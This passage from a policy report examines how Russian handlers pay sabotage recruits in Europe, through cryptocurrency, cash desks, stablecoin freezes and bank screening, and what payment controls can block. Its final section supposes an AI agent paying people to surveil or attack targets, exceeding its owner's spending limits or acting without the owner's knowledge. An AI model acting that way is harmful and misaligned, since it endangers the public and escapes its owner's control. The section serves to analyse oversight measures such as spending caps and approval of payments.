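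That is about eight reports for each person detained. This ratio doesn't show how many people accept offers, because most people who ignore one probably never report it, and police don't catch everyone who accepts. The reports are among the few records of people who refused. If the SBU allowed it, researchers could use them to check whether people who report offers differ in age or circumstances from those who accept.

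No newer total for the chatbot seems to be public. *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, a Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announcement of a new warning campaign, gives other figures for 2026: more than 300 recorded acts of sabotage and terrorism, 249 solved cases and 84 prevented ones. The prevented acts make up at most 28% of the total if the 300 include them, and about 22% if not. The SBU does not say how many of the 84 it prevented because somebody reported an approach.

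The new campaign warns that Russian recruiters may pose as employers, volunteers, police officers or people on dating sites. This should help deceived and unwitting proxies most, but it will do less for people who know the job is arson and want the money. Participants at RUSI's workshop recommended telling such people that the recruiter will treat them as expendable and won't protect them. Recruits who ignore the risk of prison may still care about not being paid, and there are plenty of examples to show them. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car instead of the €10,000 he had been promised, and Roman Lavrynovych got nothing for the London fires.

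Denmark's security service has warned the public about Russian approaches, and Poland has announced an app for reporting suspicious activity. RUSI suggests aiming campaigns at recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers, and paying rewards for reports. Rewards might persuade people to report messages they would otherwise delete, but they would also attract invented reports. A campaign aimed at Ukrainian refugees could also make their neighbours suspicious of them.

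None of these campaigns seems to have a published evaluation. Counting reports isn't enough to show whether a campaign works, because a rise could mean that more people recognise the offers or that Russia is sending more of them. A government could start a campaign in half of its regions, chosen at random, and compare the number of completed attacks there with the number in the other half. Attacks are probably too rare in most of Europe for this to give a clear answer, but it might in Ukraine, which has hundreds a year.

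## What payment controls can block

Most recruits act for money, so a handler has to pay them or convince them that payment is coming. A payment often leaves a record that is harder to delete than a chat. Banks and cryptocurrency companies can see some of these records and can refuse or freeze some payments.

### From the instigator to the recruit

A cryptocurrency payment typically has four stages. It starts with a source of funds, such as a state budget or a gang's profits. A broker exchanges some of this money for cryptocurrency. The handler sends the cryptocurrency to the recruit's wallet, a program that stores the secret code needed to spend it. The recruit then exchanges it for cash, because few landlords or shops accept cryptocurrency.

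A blockchain is a public ledger that lists the sending address, receiving address and amount of each cryptocurrency transfer, but no names. Companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money have their customers' names on file if they do "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks.

Cryptocurrency is the most common way to pay for sabotage, according to RUSI. Of the two cases traced in its January 2026 paper, one involved Bitcoin and the other USDT. Bitcoin has no company in charge of it, and its price fluctuates. USDT is a stablecoin, issued by a company (Tether) that tries to keep each coin worth one dollar. The stablecoin market was worth about $317 billion by April 2026, according to RUSI's *Could Stablecoins be the Future of Payments and Financial Integrity?*. Many people use stablecoins for cheap transfers abroad, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international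 standards against money laundering, calls them the most popular virtual asset in illicit transactions.

### Laken Pavan's Bitcoin

In April 2024 Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian who supported Russia's war, travelled to Russian-occupied Donetsk. He later told Polish prosecutors that men from the FSB had detained him there, promised him Russian citizenship and a flat if he worked for them, and threatened to kill him if he refused. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from more than 1,400 pages of court documents.

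The FSB sent Pavan to Copenhagen, where he soon ran short of money. He asked his handler, "Slon", for Bitcoin, but he could not find a machine in Denmark that would turn it into cash. Poland reportedly has more than 200 exchange desks, so he flew to Warsaw. Slon sent him more than $500 over two days (RUSI says roughly $600). Soon after he arrived, Pavan, drunk and frightened, asked a hotel receptionist to call the police. A Polish court sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

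Pavan couldn't get cash in Denmark because of the missing machine. This delayed him and sent him to another country, but it didn't end the operation. He also told police that he had received $2,000 in cash before leaving Donetsk. If so, roughly four-fifths of his money came from a place where no European payment control applied.

Two tracing companies followed the Bitcoin back from Slon's wallets to a large wallet that had processed about $600 million since June 2022. Reuters could not find out who owned it. One company noticed that transfers from the connected wallets took place during Moscow business hours, but Kyiv and Istanbul keep the same time as Moscow in May. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau, told Saito and colleagues that wallets and transaction patterns alone could not prove that Russian intelligence was responsible. Pavan's testimony and his messages to Slon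 are better evidence.

Tracing the money further back was also less useful, because some of it seems to have come from a mining pool, where people combine their computing power to earn new Bitcoin. A pool mixes the earnings of thousands of people, so investigators can't easily tell whose money reached Pavan.

### One wallet, three saboteurs

Someone from a blockchain tracing company told RUSI's workshop in Warsaw about a case involving the GRU, in which three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in USDT from the same broker's wallet. Analysts traced all three payments to one source, probably a business in Ukraine that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. RUSI gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check the account, and tracing companies have an interest in showing that tracing works.

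If the account is right, the broker's wallet could have helped police find the other two saboteurs. Suppose they arrest the first one and find the payment on his phone. The blockchain shows every other address the wallet has paid, including those of the other two. It would also show a new recruit's address as soon as the broker paid him, perhaps before he had attacked anything.

A broker may have hundreds of honest customers, and it is not a crime to receive money from a wallet that also paid a saboteur. Police would have to ask exchanges who owned each address the wallet paid, then look for other reasons to suspect someone.

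Authorities struggle to know which wallets to watch because nothing on the blockchain marks a wallet as a handler's. They usually identify one only after arresting someone paid from it. In Pavan's case, they learned the addresses because he turned himself in. RUSI therefore wants financial investigators involved from the start of a sabotage case. If they wait until trial preparation to examine the payments, the broker may already have paid several more recruits.

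Police might learn an address sooner by answering recruiters' advertisements, as reporters have done, if the handler paid something in advance.

### Cash desks

In RUSI's interviews, experts identified the conversion of cryptocurrency into cash as the most important and most vulnerable part of the chain. People can send each other cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, but a recruit who wants cash needs someone to supply it, often a business that police can visit and a regulator can close.

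Some of these businesses are informal desks where people exchange cryptocurrency for cash in person. RUSI describes desks that ask for few documents or none, and one workshop participant identified 15 operators on one street in Toronto. RUSI's first proposal is to require small exchanges and cash desks to do basic KYC checks. A desk that had checked Pavan's passport could have told investigators who collected the money.

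The second proposal would require each desk to use fixed wallet addresses, or at least addresses an auditor can check. Investigators now have to visit a desk to find out which addresses it uses, and the desk can change them at any time. If desks had to register their addresses, police could see that a suspicious payment had ended at a particular desk and ask for its customer records.

RUSI also wants faster asset freezes and better data sharing between police, banks and tracing companies, because each has only part of the information. After a warehouse arson, police may know a suspect's name but not his wallet, and a tracing company that knows the wallet may not know about the arson.

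A fourth idea is to put warnings about recruitment near cash desks and on exchange platforms. The warnings are cheap and could reach people who have already taken small jobs but might still refuse a worse one.

The main weakness of all these proposals is that recruits can travel, as Pavan did. Strict checks in one country may mostly drive recruits to another, so enforcement would have to improve across Europe.

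### What EU law already requires

The EU already has many of the rules that RUSI wants enforced. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a business that exchanges cryptocurrency for cash needs a licence. The longest transition period for older businesses ended on 1 July 2026. A related regulation requires licensed companies to collect information about the sender and recipient of each transfer. Inside the EU, exchange desks that ask customers no questions are therefore mainly an enforcement problem.

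From July 2027, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will require cryptocurrency companies to verify a customer's identity even for the smallest one-off exchange. It will also give banks and cryptocurrency companies a common legal framework for sharing information about suspicious customers. According to Integrity Insights, a podcast on financial crime, national supervisors were due to start collecting new data on companies' risks and controls in October 2026.

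A February 2026 report by the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, drawing on information from 25 jurisdictions, found substantial progress in regulating cryptocurrency since 2023 (summarised by Kanstinger, 2026, in *MONEYVAL*). In late October FATF agreed to speed up its checks on whether countries' rules work in practice. The first results are due in June 2027, according to a column by Filip Pronin (2026), who heads Ukraine's financial monitoring service.

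RUSI published its paper before MiCA's last transition period ended, so some of the desks it was worried about may since have closed or obtained licences. There seems to be no public count of how many. Several of the paper's examples were in North America and London, where EU rules don't apply.

RUSI's *The Financial Dimension of EU Internal Security Threats* reports that, according to the European Commission's security strategy, Europol's mandate does not cover sabotage. This is a further obstacle to sharing information about it. Europol can more easily help trace a gang's payment for a shooting than a foreign state's payment for a fire, although the two payments may look identical.

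### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze coins in a particular wallet so their owner can't spend them. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Tether and Circle, the two largest stablecoin issuers, froze $2.4 billion of it, according to RUSI's *Who Polices the Blockchain?*. They did this with little help from any government.

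Tether could in principle have frozen the USDT sent to the three saboteurs, but no company could have frozen Pavan's Bitcoin while it was in his own wallet. Tether would also have needed to know which wallets to freeze. Unlike the enormous and widely reported theft from Binance, a $1,000 payment attracts no attention, and the recruit may have cashed it out before anyone asks for a freeze.

Freezing the broker's wallet would affect more recruits than freezing one payment. But it would also block honest customers' money and warn the handler that police had found the wallet. If police kept watching instead, they might identify more recruits, but one of those recruits might attack someone in the meantime. Watching seems better than freezing only when police can identify recruits quickly.

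Russia is also trying to depend less on coins that Western-linked companies can freeze. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* describes a rouble-backed stablecoin, A7A5, as part of an effort to build a financial system outside Western oversight. According to RUSI, FATF has warned that criminal networks may develop stablecoins that resist freezing. A recruit in Warsaw would still have to find somebody willing to exchange such a coin for cash, which would make the desks that offer this service more important.

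Cutting off Russia's money is unlikely to stop sabotage. If each of the 151 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC counted had cost $10,000 in payments to recruits, the total would be about $1.5 million over four years. Authorities froze more than $26 million in one operation against Garantex, a Russia-linked exchange, in March 2025, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. Such operations may damage the networks that move Russian money, but sabotage costs little enough to continue despite them. Using payment records to find recruits is probably more useful than trying to make attacks unaffordable.

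### Searching for small payments

Payments to recruits look much like other small transfers. According to Internetua (2026), Alexandru Musteață, the head of Moldova's security service, said recruiters offered people €20, €50, €100 or more depending on the task. At RUSI's workshop, one participant said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in Western Europe.

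Suppose a country's banks and cryptocurrency companies handle 20 million small transfers a month, 20 of which pay for sabotage. The table compares four ways of looking for those 20. All of its numbers are invented.

| What investigators check | Transfers to check | Sabotage payments found | Share that pay for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every small transfer | 20,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 1 million |
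| Transfers flagged by a very good automatic test | About 100,000 | 16 | About 1 in 6,250 |
| All transfers from one known broker's wallet | 400 | 3 | About 1 in 133 |
| Transfers from that wallet similar in size to a known sabotage payment | 30 | 3 | 1 in 10 |

The automatic test catches 80% of the sabotage payments and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others, but that still produces about 100,000 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would require about 100 full-time staff. Many of the people flagged would probably be students, or refugees getting money from relatives, and some might lose access to their accounts while a bank investigated.

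Starting from a known wallet finds fewer of the payments but wastes far less effort. It also requires an arrest or tip to reveal the wallet first, so payment screening works better for extending an investigation than for starting one.

Banks currently get little help spotting or reporting payments for sabotage. In *Why banks need guidance on Russian sabotage financing*, McGlynn (2026) writes that the signals are "close to invisible" to bank staff and that governments have issued no alerts about them. Staff who suspect sabotage have no specific way to mark it in their reports. *Combatting the Illicit Financing of Hybrid Threats*, by Allison and Ihnatenko, also calls for better descriptions of what such payments look like, though the two papers are not independent because McGlynn works with RUSI's finance centre.

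An American alert shows how a marking system could work. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit asked banks to put a particular code in reports about certain suspicious transfers directed by foreign agents, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026). The alert is not about sabotage, but a similar code for sabotage would cost very little and would let investigators find and compare reports from different banks. It wouldn't help a bank notice the payment, though, and the unit warns that reports can include lawful transfers.

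### When no payment arrives

Payment controls have the least effect when recruits receive no traceable payment. Participants at RUSI's workshop described couriers carrying cash across borders. The teenager who burned an IKEA store in Lithuania received a used car, which no bank would have linked to the attack.

Roman Lavrynovych acted on his handler's promises, so there was no payment to block. Banks also can't prevent an attack if the handler pays only afterward, although a record of the payment may help police prevent the next one. Banks have a better chance of preventing an attack when the handler sends money in advance for travel or materials.

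Stricter controls might give handlers a believable excuse for not paying. A recruit who is told that a bank blocked his reward may agree to another job in the hope of getting both payments. This is speculation, but it is a reason to combine payment controls with public warnings that recruits often don't get paid.

Members of Com networks mostly want status, which leaves no financial record. However, Steven Rai of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found recent offers of cryptocurrency for attacks. If someone really is paying, investigators may be able to trace the payments to an organiser they could not otherwise identify.

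Blackmail doesn't require payment either, so bank records are little help against the Russian handlers who pose as Ukrainian security officers. A €20,000 transfer from a gang to a fourteen-year-old would be much easier to notice.

### Payments by AI agents

No public case seems to involve an AI agent paying someone to carry out an attack. An agent can't open a bank account in its own name because it is not a legal person. It has to use the account of a person or company that the bank has put through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Police who traced a payment from that account would reach the account holder, who might have ordered the attack or might not have known what the agent was doing, so police would also need the agent's records.

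An AI agent can also control a cryptocurrency wallet, and neither a person nor a program has to pass an identity check to create one. The checks happen when somebody buys cryptocurrency or exchanges it for cash, so cash desks would matter as much for an AI handler as for a human one. RentAHuman's move from stablecoins to cards and bank transfers should make its customers easier to identify, because a bank has normally checked who holds the card or account.

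Account holders can also limit what an agent spends. Suppose the restaurant owner from the earlier example gives his agent £500 a month to bring in more customers. The limit would stop the agent from paying the $1,500 that recruiters offered for burning a NATO vehicle, but not from paying someone €50 to watch a building. The agent could also still promise a recruit more money than the account holds.

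Restricting whom the agent may pay would probably work better. If the owner had to approve the first payment to each new person, he might wonder why money for advertising was going to a seventeen-year-old boy. But if the agent hired 40 people a month to hand out leaflets, the owner might soon approve every request without reading it.

Spending limits and approval requirements help when an agent does something its owner never wanted, but an owner who wants the harm will approve the payment or remove the limit. The bank or marketplace would then have to notice the payments. One account paying dozens of unconnected people is unusual for a private person, though normal for a survey company or a delivery business.

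Escrow gives a marketplace a record that connects the customer, the worker and the task, and lets it delay a payment while someone checks a suspicious job. But escrow also reassures workers that the money exists, and doubt about payment is one of the few things that might make a recruit refuse. A marketplace should therefore check a job before it accepts the customer's money, not just before it pays the worker.

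An AI agent that directed many recruits would also give police more chances to find its wallet. If each recruit had a 10% chance of arrest, and the arrests were independent, police would have about a 27% chance of catching at least one of three recruits and a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of 100. One arrest could lead police to the others if the same wallet had paid them all and somebody checked it in time.
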